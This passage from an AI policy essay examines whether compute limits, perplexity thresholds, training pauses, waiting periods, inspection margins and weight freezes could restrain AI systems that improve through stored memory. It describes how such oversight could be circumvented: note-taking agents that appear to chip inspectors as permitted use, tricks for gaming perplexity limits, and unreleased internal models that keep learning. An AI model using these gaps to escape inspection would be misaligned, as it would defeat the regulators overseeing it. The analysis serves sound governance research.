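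Inspectors would check compliance by monitoring AI chips, and would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. This check would probably detect repeated weight updates. But an agent that improves by writing notes only runs an existing model, so its chips would appear to be in permitted use.

The agent might not need a monitored facility at all. The treaty would allow groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside such facilities. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory between them, roughly enough to run a model the size of Composer. They could also do some training. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% of that speed, the group would reach the post-training limit in

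10²³ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about six months.

Scher and colleagues know that computation is only part of the problem. They would prefer limits based on capability, and they warn that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective. They also want to restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Such a restriction could cover a team designing a better memory system, but it would be much harder to apply to an agent that takes notes during its ordinary work, because nobody is doing research.

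### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that is closer to ability than training compute is. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the *i*th token of a text the probability *pᵢ*, and there are *N* tokens, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

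A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A lower figure is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. The limits would be a series of temporary ones, whereas the Statement calls for a prohibition. Pachocki reasons that the many techniques developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text.

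Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would also be easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

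OpenAI's figures support Kaplan's objection. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's level would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but permitted most of OpenAI's other progress until late 2025. Some of the apparent standstill may come from a change in how the models divide text into tokens. Perplexity has improved considerably since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict OpenAI much more now than it would have earlier.

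In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's capability score from that perplexity and its release date. At a given perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a limit left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

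In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover describe an extreme way to game a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, which makes the model's perplexity infinite, but the model could be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice a trick this obvious but think subtler ones may exist. They still support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider set of restrictions.

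Learning from stored memory would almost certainly not change a system's perplexity. Its developer measures the base model on a fixed collection of text, and a model whose weights have not changed gets the same score however many notes its agents have stored. A tester could add the notes to the model's input, but a note about how one database labels its columns would hardly help the model predict unrelated text. The developer would also miss the effect of live updates to the weights if it tested only the original base model. Testing each new checkpoint would not solve this, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at its work and worse at predicting ordinary text.

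Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not account for advances outside pre-training, and the proposal allows for other measurements. A ban would have to rely mostly on those for a system that improves in use.

### What pausing a training run leaves going

In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary. No security incident prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, says that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to develop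 AI safely.

The delay postpones a new base model and any improvement that depends on it, but Anthropic can still train its existing models further, give them better tools and memory, or use them to do research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might use the time and computing power for post-training. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calculates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the model behind the figure probably underestimates the effect slightly.

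Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. These figures and Lifland's come from the same model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other.

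Gradual improvement could prevent the waiting period from ever starting. If a company updates its research model every five hours, no single version is significantly more capable than the one before. In the estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland avoids this problem by assuming that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, but calls this generous.

A waiting period on every update would work as a rolling delay. With a 60-day wait, researchers would always use the version from 60 days ago. If the system produced a new version every five hours, the one in use would be 288 versions old. Nobody would have to decide which version counted as new. The agents' memory would also have to be 60 days old, because otherwise they could use recent lessons with the older weights.

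### How far below the line to stop

A ban has to stop a gradually improving system some distance below the level that it prohibits. Inspectors check the system only from time to time, stopping it takes a while, and their measurements may be wrong. The distance needed is

margin = growth rate × (time between checks + time to react) + measurement error.

Suppose a government sets the prohibited level at 100 points on some scale of ability. A system gains 2 points a month, inspectors visit every three months, stopping the improvement takes one month, and a test can be wrong by 3 points. The government then needs a margin of 2 × (3 + 1) + 3 = 11 points, so it has to act when a test shows a score of 89.

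In the worst case, a test shows just under 89 when the true score is almost 92. The inspectors leave, and the system reaches 98 before they return. They order the developer to stop, and by the time it has done so, the system is at 100.

With monthly checks, the margin falls to 2 × (1 + 1) + 3 = 7 points, and the system may reach 93. The government gives up less useful ability for the same protection. That only works if the monthly tests are as accurate as the quarterly ones. If testing more often meant that results could be wrong by 7 points, the margin would be 11 again.

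A rate of 2 points a month is realistic for planned training. The capability scores of GPT-4o and o3 were 22 points apart, and OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart. Ivanov's rate for models with the same perplexity is much slower, at 6.9 points a year, or less than 0.6 a month. At that rate, with quarterly checks and the same reaction time and error, the margin would have to be just over 5 points. Nobody has published a comparable rate for a general-purpose system that learns in use.

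The formula assumes that growth is steady. If it speeds up after the government sets the margin, the margin may be too small:

| | Margin at 2 points a month | Margin at 4 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly checks | 11 | 19 |
| Monthly checks | 7 | 11 |
| Continuous monitoring | 5 | 7 |

Suppose a government expects a system to improve by 2 points a month and allows for 11 points of improvement between checks. If the system instead improves by 4 points a month, monthly checks would be safe but quarterly checks would not, because it would gain 12 points between them. The government should plan for the fastest growth it thinks plausible, especially since AI increasingly helps to improve AI. Sudden jumps are worse because they can't be predicted from the past rate. A developer could cause one by merging what thousands of copies had learned, or by connecting a system to a powerful new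 tool. Changes like these should require a test beforehand, whatever the date of the next inspection.

Reaction time also depends on how the system improves. A company can stop its own updates within hours and restore an earlier version in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It may take much longer to find and remove notes that customers' agents have copied to each other. If the weights are public, the developer cannot stop other people's copies, so no margin is large enough.

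### Keeping released systems frozen

A simpler rule would prohibit any change to a model's weights after release. The developer could still train a new version, but would have to test it fully before replacing the old one. China already prohibits medical devices from learning while in use.

The rule would stop loops like Cursor's and keep safety tests valid for longer. It would also remove weight updates from the growth rate in the formula, so most large gains would arrive with new versions, which inspectors could test in advance. Enforcement would be fairly easy where a company runs the model on secure hardware, because any change in the cryptographic record of the weights would show a violation.

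The rule would probably impose little direct burden today, because continuous updating is not known to be common. The burden would grow if learning during use became the main source of progress, as Dwarkesh Patel expects. A country that imposed the rule alone could then fall behind others. The rule should also let developers return at any time to an earlier version that has passed a full assessment.

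The freeze would have to cover models that companies use internally. Otherwise, a laboratory could keep its released model fixed while an unreleased version learned every day from the research of the laboratory's staff. The unreleased version could be more dangerous, because it would be helping to build its successors.

The rule would not cover stored memory unless lawmakers mentioned it. To cover memory, the rule would have to apply to the whole system and require its memory to return to the tested state after each task. Users would be worse off, because a coding agent would lose what it had stored about how a project works and an assistant would lose its user's preferences.

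Lawmakers could instead let agents keep notes for one user or project, but require a test before a company shares stored programs and procedures among customers. This would slow the spread of dangerous skills without removing the most ordinary uses of memory. But one agent could still become very capable through its own notes and programs.

### If base models set the ceiling

Supporters of compute limits can reply that if the base model sets a ceiling on what later training and memory can achieve, a ban on large training runs still limits every system built on existing models. Pachocki's view that other techniques mostly harness what pre-training produces gives this argument some support. The evidence for such a ceiling is mixed.

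A ceiling helps only if it is below the prohibited level. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then. Larsen and colleagues were less confident about the models of December 2026. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build even smarter systems despite a limit on perplexity.

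These views are compatible because developers trained stronger base models in the intervening year. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so each model finished before a ban may raise the limit on how capable later improvements can make AI systems. Delaying a ban on large training runs would therefore make it less useful and make checks on existing systems more important.

Governments would struggle to find out where the ceiling is. The direct method is to take the best existing base model and improve it as far as possible with more training, memory and tools, which is the work a ban is meant to prevent. Researchers could experiment on smaller models and extrapolate, but the effect of later training has varied so much between subjects that their estimate would need a wide margin of its own.
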